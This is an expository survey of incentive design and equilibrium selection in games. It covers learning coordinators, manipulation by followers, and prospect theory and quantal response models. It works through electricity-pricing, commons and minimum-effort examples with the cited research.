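One proposed method for games with corners is minorization-maximization. It uses a minorizing function, which equals the potential function at the current outcome and lies below it everywhere else. Here that function is the potential minus a weight times the squared distance from the current outcome. In each round, a coordinator finds the joint actions that maximise the minorizing function, and the players adopt them. The potential can't fall, because its value at the new outcome is at least as high as the minorizing function's value there, which is at least as high as the old potential.

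If the weight is 0.1, each round halves the distance to the best outcome. The players move from (4, −4) to (2, −2) to (1, −1), and after seven rounds they are at about (0.03, −0.03). Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per round whenever the regularizing term is present. Without it, the method still reaches a highest point of the potential, but they don't prove that it does so at this rate.

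Here the coordinator gets both players to move at once, and in this example neither has a reason to refuse if it trusts the other to move. If player 1 expects player 2 to go to −2, its best response is 2. In games where the suggested outcome is not an equilibrium, a self-interested player might ignore the suggestion. The method is therefore better seen as a way for cooperating users or machines to compute an equilibrium than as a model of how selfish players learn. Each round also requires a joint calculation, which in some games is almost as hard as the original problem.

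In the electricity example of Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, two buyers share the benefit −(x1 − 4)² − (x2 − 4)². The coordinator adjusts prices to reduce the squared gap between this benefit and its target while the buyers take minorization-maximization steps. The benefit starts at −18, at the point (1, 1), and reaches −4, −4.5 and −5 in three separate runs. An earlier version, in which the buyers followed gradients, oscillated on the way.

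The value of the benefit doesn't determine how much each of the two buyers consumes. The benefit is −4 at every point on a circle of radius 2 around (4, 4), but the buyers' total consumption on that circle ranges from 5.17 to 10.83. A coordinator that cares about the load on the grid therefore needs a different target.

In the example, the buyers would take about 4.14 and 6.1 units without prices, and the shared benefit would be −4.43, so the target of −5 is worse for the shared benefit than doing nothing. The coordinator could reach the target by paying buyer 2 about 0.26 per unit to consume 6.23, or by charging buyer 2 about 8.66 per unit so that it consumes only 1.77. Both policies meet the target equally well, but they have opposite effects on buyer 2. The prices an adaptive rule ends up with depend on its starting prices and step sizes.

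### Players who mislead a learning coordinator

A coordinator that learns from behaviour gives players a reason to behave differently. Suppose that user 2 knows about the three trials with the workshops and acts throughout as if its nuisance were 50% larger than it is. The coordinator will offer it 12 per unit at (6, 4) instead of 8, so user 2 will collect 48 instead of 32 for the same 4 units. It could gain another 2 in any single round by taking 5 units, but that would reveal the pretence. User 2 also benefits in the trial without subsidies, where its cost falls from 12.5 to 10.7 because user 1 makes up only part of the missing use.

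Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, work out how much damage this can do. In their model, a leader repeatedly estimates one private number, the follower's type, from noisy observations of the follower's actions, and uses the estimate in a linear incentive rule. The follower knows how the leader learns. Its loss in each round rises with the square of its deviation from its honest response and with the square of the distance between the leader's estimate and the estimate the follower wants. So the follower weighs a loss now against a better rule in later rounds.

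The follower's budget C limits the expected sum of its squared deviations, scaled by a constant. Compared with knowing the follower's type, the leader's total loss over T rounds is on the order of log T or C, whichever is larger, up to a maximum of order T. With no manipulation, the loss grows only like log T, so the average loss per round soon becomes negligible. If the follower can deviate by a fixed amount in every round, C grows in proportion to T and so does the loss.

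No learning policy can do better in the worst case. A follower can copy the behaviour of a slightly different type, so that the leader sees the same observations from both. A leader that learned that other type accurately would be easy to fool. Güçlü and colleagues also prove that a simple running average of past observations, adjusted for the effect of the leader's own estimates, achieves the best possible order of loss. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's budget to use it.

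Manipulation by the follower can occasionally help the leader. In one example, the leader uses a poor learning rule. The true type is 1, but the rule's average estimate is 0.462. The follower would like the estimate to be 3. With a tiny budget, the follower pushes the average up to 0.476, which is closer to the truth, and the leader's average loss falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget about 30 times larger, the loss rises to 0.1546. The small gain exists only because the leader's rule was biased.

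A coordinator that charges externality prices can be misled even though it doesn't estimate private costs. The workshops' subsidy under the slow rule settles at 2 × (10 − total), so either user can raise it by using less. If user 2 held its use at 1.67 units instead of 2.86, user 1 would take 6.67, the total would fall from 8.57 to 8.33 and the subsidy would rise from 2.86 to 3.33. User 2's cost after the subsidy would drop from 2.04 to zero, while user 1's would rise from 2.04 to 2.78. Updating the price more slowly doesn't prevent this, but it makes user 2 wait longer for the higher subsidy.

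Manipulation is much harder in large groups. On the street with 1,000 drivers and a toll worth 10 minutes, one driver who stayed away would lower the toll by only a hundredth of a minute, so many drivers would have to act together to manipulate it.

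## Designing for players who misjudge risk or choose with error

If both workshops treat each 1 of subsidy as worth only 0.80, a coordinator who knows this can still bring them to (6, 4) by paying 7.5 and 10 per unit instead of 6 and 8. Many researchers therefore want the coordinator to predict how people will respond, including their mistakes, and to design the incentive for that response.

The coordinator stays rational in these models. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues argue that a company or government agency may have legal or ethical reasons not to act on subjective feelings about risk, while its customers do act on them. Researchers mostly model the customers with prospect theory, which describes systematic misjudgements of risk, or quantal response, which describes random errors in choosing.

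### Prospect theory

In the standard account of risky choice, people value an option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a different account to fit the choices people made in experiments. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses affect them more than equal gains. Each additional gain or loss matters less the further it is from the reference point, so people avoid risk when they stand to gain and often seek it when they stand to lose. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to larger ones.

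A common formula for the value of a gain or loss z is

v(z) = z^0.88 for gains, and v(z) = −2.25 × (−z)^0.88 for losses.

A second formula turns a probability q into a decision weight:

w(q) = q^γ / (q^γ + (1 − q)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, give these as typical values from empirical studies. With them, a 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%. Someone who could lose 100 on a coin toss would want to win about 274 before accepting.

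In a later version, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) apply w to the chance of doing at least as well (or as badly) as a given outcome, so the best and worst outcomes get the extra weight.

In Heijmans's calculation for the stuck car, the coordinator doesn't have to offer a bonus, because a risk-neutral neighbour (one who cares only about the average) who stands to gain 2 or lose 1 needs only a one-in-three chance of company. With the formulas above, a neighbour needs a chance of about 60%, so at even odds the coordinator has to offer each neighbour a bonus of about 0.2 to get them to push.

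If a neighbour is certain what the other will do, prospect theory doesn't change the neighbour's choice, because any increasing value function ranks certain outcomes in the same order. It is still an equilibrium for both to push, and another for neither to push.

Games in which players randomise are harder. Under the standard account, a finite game always has a Nash equilibrium, partly because a player who likes two actions equally is equally content with any random mixture of them. Decision weights can make the mixture worse than either action, and then an equilibrium may not exist. Waldner and colleagues use Leclerc's remedy, in which the randomness describes what each player believes about the others, so nobody has to randomise deliberately.

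### Choosing with error

In the quantal response model, players usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995. Their definition, as *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) restates it, requires that every action has some chance and that an action with a higher payoff always has a higher chance. The most common version is the logit rule, which *EvoQRE* (2026) applies to simulated traffic:

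probability of action a = exp(λ·u(a)) / (sum of exp(λ·u) over all actions),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of action a and λ measures how precisely the player chooses. At λ = 0 the player chooses completely at random. As λ grows, the choice approaches the best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the others' error-prone behaviour.

Errors don't change the workshops' average outcome. User 1's cost curve is a parabola, so User 1 is as likely to take slightly too much as slightly too little. With λ = 1 and subsidies of 6 and 8, the average is still (6, 4), but the total varies around 10 and each workshop pays an average penalty of 0.58 instead of zero.

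The coordinator can reduce these errors by making players lose more payoff when they make them. Suppose it again subtracts (x1 − 6)² from user 1's subsidy of 6 per unit. User 1's payoff then falls faster on both sides of 6, so the variance of its choice drops from 0.33 to 0.2. A coordinator that cares about steady use therefore has a reason to prefer this curved subsidy to a linear one.

With the stuck car, errors change the equilibria as well as the spread. If λ is 1, the game has a single equilibrium, in which each neighbour pushes about 80% of the time. Neither can count on the other staying indoors, so staying indoors is no longer stable. If λ is 5, there are again two equilibria of interest, one where the neighbours almost always push and one where they almost never do. A bonus of just over 0.27 for each person who pushes is now enough to remove the second, whereas without errors a bonus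 of 0.9 could fail. The bonus makes a mistaken push a little more likely, which gives the other neighbour a better reason to push, and so on.

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) models the coordinator as a leader facing one follower who chooses with error. The leader knows how likely each response is and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. If it still has to learn the follower's costs, it learns them faster by choosing actions whose responses reveal more about those costs.

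Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prefer prospect theory to quantal response because quantal response mostly captures random errors and misses consistent bias. For example, if a household always overestimates the danger of a price rise, its errors won't average out.

### An electricity game with a risky price

In *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria*, Krishnan K.S. and colleagues put risk into a game very similar to the workshops'. An aggregator, a company that buys electricity wholesale for a group of customers, is the coordinator. Customer i expects to use y units. It buys x units in advance at a price p. If it has bought too little, it buys the rest later at a price ξ that nobody knows in advance. If it has bought too much, it gets a refund at the same later price. Its payoff is

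b − a·G² − p·x − (y − x)·ξ,

where G is the gap between the customers' average purchase and their average forecast, and a and b are constants. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues call G² a common usage benefit, but it enters with a minus sign and is a penalty that everyone shares.

The numerical example has two users, whose forecasts are 7 and 4 units, and uses a = 0.5 and b = 10. The later price is 10 with probability one quarter and 50 with probability three quarters, so it averages 40.

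Suppose first that the users are risk-neutral. Buying one unit less in advance saves p and costs 40 later on average, a gain of p − 40. It also raises the shared penalty. If the total is D units below the forecast of 11, each user's penalty is 0.5 × (D/2)², and the next unit adds D/4. Each user therefore stops where D/4 = p − 40, or

D = 4 × (p − 40).

At a price of 41, the users buy a total of 7 units, 4 fewer than forecast. Both follow the same stopping rule, which depends only on the total, so every division of the 7 units is an equilibrium. For example, neither user wants to change if user 1 buys 5 and user 2 buys 2, or if user 1 buys all 7. The price determines the total but not how the users divide it. This game has no term like the workshops' growing nuisance, which would single out one division.

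Krishnan K.S. and colleagues let the coordinator pick one point from the line with a version of Jain's fairness index, a measure that engineers use for dividing resources. If δ1 and δ2 are the users' deviations from their forecasts, the index is

(1 + (δ1 + δ2)²) / (1 + 2 × (δ1² + δ2²)).

At (5, 2) both users are 2 below forecast and the index is 17/17 = 1, its highest value. At (7, 0) it is 17/33, or about 0.52. The rule always gives equal deviations, which each user can calculate without knowing the others' forecasts. The sacrifices can still be unequal, since at (5, 2) user 2 gives up half of its planned purchase and user 1 less than a third. Nothing in the game makes the users choose this point. At a price of 41, each unit that a user leaves for later saves it 1 on average, so each would rather be the one who buys less.

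### Different prices for different users

Now suppose user 1 pays 40 and user 2 pays 42. User 1 wants to buy more whenever the total is below 11, and user 2 wants to buy less whenever it is above 3. No total satisfies both users, and Krishnan K.S. and colleagues conclude that the game then has no equilibrium.

This is right only if users can buy and sell without limit, in which case user 1 would keep buying and user 2 would keep selling forever. But the model limits each purchase to a bounded range, and Krishnan K.S. and colleagues later proved that a game of this kind always has an equilibrium on bounded ranges, because its potential function must have a maximum there. If purchases must be between 0 and 15 units, the equilibrium is (11, 0). User 2 would like to buy less but can't, and user 1 is content with a total of 11.

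A price difference of 2 leaves the game solvable but pushes all the advance purchases onto one user, which is awkward for a coordinator that only wanted to give somebody a small discount.

### Which equilibria survive when users dislike risk

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues then replace each user's payoff z with a value v(z). In most of their results v is concave, so each extra unit of payoff adds no more value than the one before. If v is strictly concave, each extra unit adds less, and the user dislikes risk.

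In the equilibrium (11, 0) at a price of 40, user 1 has bought 4 units too many, for 160. It will get back either 40 or 200, and 160 on average. A risk-neutral user doesn't mind this gamble, but a user who dislikes risk gains nothing on average from it and so reduces its purchase towards 7. With such a user, (11, 0) is no longer an equilibrium.

At (7, 4), nobody has anything to buy or sell later, so the later price doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues call an equilibrium symmetric for a user when the risk leaves that user's payoff unchanged. They prove that an equilibrium of the risk-neutral game cannot remain an equilibrium if it exposes a user with a strictly concave value function to the later price. Which equilibria remain depends on the price and the number of such users.

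- At a price of 40, if both users dislike risk, only (7, 4) survives.
- At any other price, if both dislike risk, none of the old equilibria survives. The total has to differ from 11, so somebody must be exposed.
- At a price of 41, if only user 1 dislikes risk, (7, 0) survives. User 1 buys exactly its forecast and user 2 takes the whole shortfall.

The same happens with strictly convex value functions, since a user who enjoys risk wants more of it than the old equilibrium offers.

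These results cover only the old equilibria, which new ones replace. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that there is exactly one new equilibrium at each price when all users have the same a, pay the same price and have the value function v(z) = 1 − exp(−k·z), with the same positive k. The proof goes as follows.

1. A user who dislikes risk acts like a risk-neutral user who exaggerates the probability of bad outcomes. The exaggeration depends on how much an extra unit of payoff is worth in each outcome.
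2. With an exponential value function, anything that changes the payoff equally in all outcomes, such as the shared penalty, has no effect on this exaggeration. Only the user's own shortfall, y − x, matters. The larger it is, the higher the average later price that the user acts on.
3. All users face the same price and the same total, so in equilibrium they must act on the same average later price. They must therefore all have the same shortfall.
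4. As this common shortfall grows, the price they act on rises, while the price that would justify the shortfall falls. The two are equal at exactly one point.

The fairness rule also selected equal shortfalls. As k approaches zero, the single equilibrium approaches the fairness rule's point on the line, so users with very slight risk aversion end up close to (5, 2) at a price of 41 without the coordinator's help. Behaviour may therefore change little even though the old equilibria disappear, depending on how strongly the users dislike risk.

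### How much the price still moves people

In the example, where k is 0.1, exponential users reduce their purchases far less than risk-neutral users do. At a price of 45, risk-neutral users each buy 10 units less than their forecast if they share the shortfall equally, while exponential users each buy only about 0.21 units less. At a price of 50, risk-neutral users buy 20 units less and exponential users about 0.86 units less.

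The price of 50 is the more surprising case, because the later price is either 50 or 10, so waiting to buy never raises the price a user pays and may save 40 per unit. Yet a user with a shortfall of 0.86 won't increase it. The user would pay the shared penalty at either later price but would save only when that price is 10. In that case the user is already about 34 better off, which under this value function makes a further unit of payoff worth only about a thirtieth as much.

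At a price of 45, waiting can also lose money. Each unit left for later costs 5 more when the later price is 50, which happens three times out of four, and saves 35 otherwise. Waiting still saves 5 on average, but the users are reluctant to take the risk.

Near a price of 40, raising the price by 1 increases a risk-neutral user's shortfall by 2 units and an exponential user's by about 0.03. The exponential user stops adding to its shortfall when the shared penalty and its own dislike of risk together balance the price. For each unit of shortfall, the penalty contributes 0.5 and the dislike of risk contributes k times the variance of the later price, or 0.1 × 300 = 30.

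A coordinator who mistook exponential users for risk-neutral ones would raise its price to 41 to lower the total from 11 to 7, but the total would fall by only 0.07. Reaching 7 would require a price of about 51.

The size of the contrast depends on both sides of the comparison, and neither is very realistic. Risk-neutral users who are 20 units below forecasts of 7 and 4 have advance purchases of −13 and −16 units, meaning they have sold electricity they don't have in the hope of buying it back cheaply. If purchases couldn't be negative, these users would buy nothing in advance at any price above 42.75. With 100 users and the same a, the shared penalty would restrain each user so little that each would cut its advance purchase by 100 units if the price rose by 1.

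The exponential users, by contrast, are extremely risk-averse. With k = 0.1, a person would refuse a coin toss that risked losing 7, however large the prize. That loss is small compared with user 1's electricity bill, which is 280 at a price of 40.

### Whether these users are irrational

An economist could object that these results don't require irrational users. Expected-utility theory, the standard account, has always allowed people to dislike risk, and it represents their preferences with this kind of concave function, of which the exponential is a textbook example. The 2025 results use no decision weights, and their value functions are no steeper just below the reference point than just above it. The theorem on vanishing equilibria is correct, but it compares users who are indifferent to risk with users who dislike it, and both are rational by the usual definition.

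Krishnan K.S. and colleagues also try a value function that is log(1 + z) for gains above a reference point and a straight line for losses below it. They find that some of the old equilibria survive, because buying electricity is a cost and users are risk-neutral over losses. At (7, 4) and a price of 40, the users' payoffs are −270 and −150, well into the range of losses. At that price, every equilibrium in which user 1 buys between −2 and 12 units survives. If b were 300 instead of 10, the same users would count most of these outcomes as gains, and only (7, 4) would survive. A coordinator would have to know the users' reference point, and couldn't learn it from their bills alone.

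Loss aversion leads to a different response. Suppose that each user compares its costs with what it would have paid by buying its whole forecast in advance, and that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain. For simplicity, assume that the value function is otherwise linear, that there are no decision weights and that the shared penalty counts at face value. At a price of 45, leaving a unit for later brings an average gain of 35/4 = 8.75 and an average loss of 3.75, which counts as 8.44. The perceived net gain is only 0.31, so the total falls 1.25 short of the forecast. At 50, waiting never produces a loss, so users behave exactly as if they were risk-neutral.

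| Price in advance | Risk-neutral | Exponential, k = 0.1 | Loss-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.86 | 20 |

The table shows how many units below its forecast each user buys on average. At any price between about 32.9 and 44.8, loss-averse users buy exactly their forecast, so a coordinator who makes small price changes within this range would see no response and might conclude that prices don't work. Above that range, the response becomes very large. Exponential users respond a little at every price. A coordinator who knows only that its customers "dislike risk" can't tell which response to expect. Experiments are needed to find out how well either model matches real customers.

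### Adding decision weights and losses

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues have since moved closer to full prospect theory in two papers. The first is *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, whose learning method moved the players jointly. They add decision weights and allow a value function with a kink, such as one that is suddenly steeper for losses. They apply the value function only to each player's private reward, not to the shared benefit. This keeps the potential function, which the 2025 game lost when its users became risk-averse. The proofs still require each player's private value to be concave, so they exclude players who seek risk when facing losses. The numerical examples don't use decision weights.

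The second, *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues, 2026), drops the concavity requirement and allows S-shaped value functions. It proves that its method reaches the equilibrium with the highest potential, as long as the potential function is locally level only where it reaches its maximum.

In the example, three sellers each choose a quantity to sell at a random price of 0.5, 1 or 2. The shared benefit is highest when each sells 5 units. The study compares the full model with two simpler versions.

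| Players | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 11.56 | 12.09 | 13.66 |
| Decision weights only | 12.49 | 13.09 | 14.88 |
| Value function and decision weights | 5.62 | 5.65 | 5.91 |

The decision weights raise the quantities by 8 or 9%. The highest price has a probability of 0.2 but a weight of 0.36, so the sellers act as if the average price were 1.20 instead of 1.05. The value function more than cancels this increase. It levels off so quickly that seller 1 can never get more than 1 unit of value from its sales, even though selling 5.62 units at the highest price puts it about 9 above its reference level. Once the sellers have little more to gain for themselves, the shared benefit keeps their quantities close to 5.

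The earlier objection therefore applies here too, because the larger effect comes from the flattening of gains, which ordinary risk aversion also produces. The decision weights, which expected-utility theory can't accommodate, have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. At the equilibrium, every seller makes a gain even at the lowest price, so the risk-seeking half of the curve doesn't affect the outcome.

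The method also excludes a kink at the reference point because it needs smooth value functions, and in the example a small loss counts exactly as much as an equal gain. The usual prospect-theory formula has both this kink and risk-seeking for losses. The first paper rules out the risk-seeking and the second rules out the kink, so neither paper's proofs cover the formula. For such functions, Krishnan K.S. and colleagues point to work by Fochesato and colleagues that relies on a weaker, local kind of equilibrium.

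Neither paper works out which prices a coordinator should set for players with decision weights. The coordinator in the second paper only helps the players compute their equilibrium. Each player keeps its value function private and adds random noise to the answers it sends the coordinator, since people may not want others to know how they feel about risk. The noise has to fade for the method to reach the exact equilibrium, which weakens the privacy protection.

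### Using a lottery as the incentive

A coordinator can use decision weights directly, as Sen and Ghosh (2020) show in *Design of Incentive Mechanisms Using Prospect Theory to Promote Better Sell-back Behavior*. They study households that can sell spare solar electricity to a retailer. In the usual contract, a household promises an amount a day ahead, receives a price for each unit promised and pays a penalty for each unit it fails to deliver.

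Suppose the penalty is four times the price. A risk-neutral household promises so much that it has a 25% chance of falling short. If losses count twice as much as gains, it accepts only a 12.5% chance. Sen and Ghosh also use a weighting function, w(q) = exp(−√(−ln q)), that strongly exaggerates small probabilities, which lowers the acceptable chance to about 1.3%. A retailer that assumes customers are risk-neutral would therefore expect the household to promise much more than it does.

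Sen and Ghosh propose a lottery with a fixed prize, in which a household's chance of winning is proportional to the electricity it sells back. There is no penalty, so loss aversion does no harm, and households' exaggeration of small probabilities now helps the retailer. In their simulations, the lottery brings in more electricity than the contract and saves the retailer more money. The scheme depends on this exaggeration, which a concave value function does not capture, because a household that was only risk-averse would prefer a certain payment with the same average cost. Whether a retailer should profit from its customers' misjudgement depends on whose valuation it ought to serve.

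The effect is strongest for the first unit. Suppose each unit sold back adds 1 percentage point to the chance of winning 100, which costs the retailer 1 on average. With Sen and Ghosh's weighting function, a 1% chance counts as nearly 12%, so the first unit feels worth about 12 to the household. The second raises the chance to 2%, which counts as about 14%, so it feels worth only about 2. From the sixth unit on, each feels worth less than 1, so a guaranteed payment of 1 per unit would be a stronger incentive.

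## Which equilibrium the players will reach

With bonuses of 7 and 9 for reaching a total of 10, the workshops might settle at (6, 4) or stay at (5, 2.5). Before offering the bonuses, the coordinator has to decide which outcome to expect, and researchers disagree about how. Some let it assume that the players will reach the equilibrium it likes best, while others tell it to plan for the worst one. A third group expects the outcome to depend on where the players start and how they adjust to each other.

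The coordinator's best offer depends on which equilibrium it assumes the players will reach. An optimist pays bonuses of 16 and, if the target is again worth 20 a day, expects to gain 4 a day. A pessimist expects the workshops to stay at (5, 2.5), so it needs bonuses that remove this equilibrium. It can do this by raising user 1's bonus from 7 to 9.4, because user 1 is then better off making up the missing 2.5 units alone. The bonuses now cost 18.4, leaving the coordinator a gain of 1.6 a day. The workshops can still divide the 10 units in different ways, with user 1 taking anything from 5.76 to 7.51.

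### Planning for the best or the worst

Let a be the incentive, E(a) the set of equilibria that can follow it, and V(a, x) the coordinator's payoff if the players end up at x. Then

optimistic value = max over a of [max over x in E(a) of V(a, x)]

pessimistic value = max over a of [min over x in E(a) of V(a, x)]

The two values are equal if every incentive leads to just one equilibrium. A pessimistic coordinator may also have no best incentive. For example, any bonus above 9.375 for user 1 removes the unwanted equilibrium, but 9.375 itself does not, so any bonus that works could be slightly smaller and still work.

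Most work on leader-follower problems uses the optimistic version. This is easy to defend with a single player, who loses nothing by choosing the action the coordinator prefers when two are equally good. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, accept this argument but point out that it fails with several players, who may care a great deal which equilibrium they reach. In their example, the coordinator and two players each choose 0 or 1. The players earn nothing if their choices differ, and the coordinator loses an amount equal to their total earnings.

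| Coordinator's choice | Both players choose 0 | Both players choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 each | 3 each |
| 1 | 1 each | 100 each |

Both columns are equilibria in both rows. An optimistic coordinator chooses 1 and expects to lose 2. But the players would much prefer the other equilibrium, where they get 100 each and the coordinator loses 200. A cautious coordinator chooses 0 and loses at most 6.

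Optimism looks foolish in this example because the coordinator's interests directly oppose the players'. It is more plausible for the stuck car, where everyone prefers that both neighbours push.

A coordinator that plans for the worst exact equilibrium can still be too optimistic. In a second example, two players choose numbers s1 and s2, each at least 0 and less than 1, and each player earns s1·s2. The coordinator chooses b and earns 4b − b² − 2b·s1·s2. Both players choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since neither can earn anything alone. It is the only one, because a player whose partner chooses more than 0 can always earn more by choosing a slightly higher number. The coordinator therefore chooses b = 2 and expects to earn 4. But if both players choose 0.99, each would gain less than 0.01 by changing, so they may well stop there. The coordinator then earns only 0.08, whereas with b = 1 it would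 have earned at least 1 whatever the players did.

Li and colleagues want the coordinator to consider every outcome in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy, find the worst of these outcomes, and see how it changes as ε shrinks to zero.

For games that unfold over time, one method replaces the search through equilibria with an imaginary opponent. The opponent chooses the players' actions to hurt the coordinator, but incurs a penalty to the extent that those actions are not an equilibrium. As the penalty weight grows, the coordinator's value in this simpler problem rises to its guaranteed value in the original one. In one example, two players choose numbers between 0 and 2 and only want to match, so every matching pair is an equilibrium. If they match at m, a coordinator that chose c earns c + 2m² − 2mc per unit of time, apart from a random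 term that does not depend on anyone's choice. An optimistic coordinator chooses c = 0, which earns 8 if the players match at 2 but nothing if they match at 0. A cautious one chooses c = 1, which guarantees 0.5. The penalty method gives 0.39 with a penalty weight of 1 and 0.49 with a weight of 10.

Here, the cautious choice guarantees 0.5 but gives up any chance of 8. It is also hard to compute in general, and Li and colleagues leave a complete solution for future work.

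### When a nudge cannot secure the favoured response

A coordinator may be able to break ties itself. In Halac's example, paying slightly more than the cost of joining was enough to ensure that nobody was indifferent. Game theorists call a response inducible if the coordinator can get arbitrarily close to it through tiny changes to its commitment, each of which leaves the player with only one best response.

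This reply works for many games, but *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) shows that it can fail when rewards are uncertain and people dislike uncertainty. A convex risk measure assigns values to uncertain rewards so that a blend of two rewards is worth at least the average of their separate values, weighted the same way, which means that diversifying never hurts and often helps.

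In Sinha's example, the coordinator commits to taking its first action with probability p. One player then chooses between actions A and B, taking A with probability q. The player strictly prefers B if p is below one half and A if p is above it. If p is exactly one half, the player is indifferent between all values of q.

The coordinator earns q in one state of the world and 1 − q in the other, with equal probability. It values this gamble at the average payoff minus the average shortfall below that average. If the player mixes evenly between the two actions (q = 0.5), the coordinator earns 0.5 for certain. If the player always takes the same action (q = 0 or 1), the coordinator earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, which it values at only 0.25.

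An optimistic coordinator sets p to one half and expects 0.5, assuming the player will mix evenly between A and B. But a slightly higher p makes the player take A every time, and a slightly lower p makes it take B every time. Since no small change in p produces the even mixture, the coordinator has to rely on the player to choose it. The pessimistic value is 0.25.

Sinha also identifies two conditions that together rule out this problem. The player must strictly prefer a blend of two equally good rewards to either one alone, unless the rewards differ only by a constant, and the actions it might mix must not duplicate each other's rewards. Then the player has exactly one best response to every commitment, that response changes smoothly with the commitment, and the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal. Exponential risk aversion, which left the electricity game with a single equilibrium,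 meets the first condition, but the measure in the example does not. Even when both conditions hold, finding a nearly optimal commitment is NP-hard.

### Adding a small term to the payoffs

A coordinator can also change the game slightly so that only one equilibrium remains. In the risk-neutral electricity game at a price of 41, every division of 7 units between the two users was an equilibrium. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues add a term λ·H(x) to the shared benefit in games of this kind. H is never positive and has a single peak, and λ is a small weight. The new potential function has exactly one highest point, and that point is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. No player could gain more there than

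ε = −λ·a1·H(x†),

where a1 is the largest weight that any player puts on the shared benefit, and x† is the point where H is highest among all the points that maximise the original potential function. Halving λ halves this limit. The proof is short.

1. Since H is never positive, the original potential at the selected point is at least as high as the new potential there.
2. The selected point maximises the new potential, so its value there is at least the value at x†, which is the original maximum plus λ·H(x†).
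3. The original potential at the selected point is therefore at most −λ·H(x†) below its maximum. A player's gain from changing its own action equals the change in potential times that player's weight, which gives the limit.

The choice of H determines which equilibrium the players end up near. Suppose the coordinator uses H = −(x1 − 7)² − (x2 − 4)², which penalises departures from the users' forecasts, and sets λ to 0.01. The users then buy about (5.04, 2.04), close to the equal sacrifice at (5, 2), and by the formula neither can gain more than 0.04 by deviating. With H = −x1² − x2², each user would buy about 3.43 units.

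The coordinator can turn the term into an actual charge by billing each user 0.005 times the square of its departure from its forecast. This costs each user only about 0.02 at the selected point, but the incentive is weak. If the users were at (7, 0), user 2's best response to the new charge would be to buy 0.15 units, which would improve its payoff by 0.003 on an electricity bill of about 160, a gain few customers would notice. A smaller λ brings the selected point closer to a true equilibrium of the original game but gives the players less reason to move there.

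The shared benefit also has to be smooth, or players can still get stuck, as they did at (4, −4).

### Announcing a target and shaping expectations

If the neighbours with the stuck car each expect the other to push, they will both push, so asking them may be enough. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) develops a general method based on expectations. A conjecture is a rule that tells a player how another player will respond to its own action. The coordinator chooses a target, then looks for conjectures that make the target each player's best choice and that correctly predict what the others do at the target.

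One of their examples is a common resource of K units, from which each of two players earns ln(own use) + ln(what is left). With 12 units, each player takes 4 at the Nash equilibrium and earns 2.77, but each would earn 2.89 if both took 3. The coordinator gives both players the conjecture "the other will take as much as I do". A player who believes this chooses their own use, x, to maximise ln(x) + ln(12 − 2x), and so takes 3. The other player also takes 3, so the conjecture appears to be right.

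But this conjecture is correct only at the target. If player 1 took 4.5 while player 2 stayed at 3, player 1 would earn 3.01, not the 2.60 it expected. A player who experimented once would discover this. The other player's best response is actually to cut its use by half a unit for each extra unit player 1 takes. If both players believed this, each would take 4.8 units and earn 2.44, less than at the Nash equilibrium.

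The same problem is much larger in a game devised by Olsder, which resembles two firms setting prices. The players' payoffs are 19,984 and 5,284 at the Nash equilibrium, and the designed conjectures raise them to 38,040 and 21,404. However, if player 2 keeps to the target, player 1 can get about 165,000 by abandoning it.

A coordinator can use money to make the players' conjectures true. Morri and colleagues first describe one that pays or charges each player the difference between what it actually earns and what its conjecture predicts. In the commons, it would charge player 1 about 0.41 for taking 4.5 units, which removes the temptation to take that much. No money changes hands at the target. The rule responds to what the players do, and it works only if they expect the coordinator to enforce it.

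If players would not trust a conjecture from a central authority, the coordinator can use a decentralised version and tell each player only what it should earn at the target. The player then finds an action and a conjecture consistent with that payoff. This may not be enough information. A commons player told to expect 2.89 could take 4 units, believing that the other will take 3 plus an eighth of whatever the first player takes. This fits the announced payoff exactly, but if both players did it, they would be back at the Nash equilibrium. In simulations with up to 50 players, Morri and colleagues found that the decentralised version did best in the larger games, where the centralised version sometimes found no solution.

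An announcement is more likely to work when the target is already an equilibrium. A neighbour who expects the other to push can do no better than push, and won't find a better option by experimenting. The announcement can settle which equilibrium the players reach, but it can't keep them at an outcome that one of them wants to leave.

### What groups do in the laboratory

Real groups often end up at an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. Economists study this with the minimum-effort game, in which a player's payoff falls with its own effort and rises with the lowest effort in the group. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the highest is best for everyone. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the original experiments, which had seven sessions of 14 to 16 people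 each. By the tenth round, the lowest effort in every session was the minimum allowed, and 72% of participants were choosing it. When people played in pairs, they almost always reached the highest effort.

Group size matters because one cautious player is enough to waste the others' effort, and once they see this, they reduce it. If each player independently has a 10% chance of playing safe, the chance that at least one does is 19% in a pair and 79% in a group of 15.

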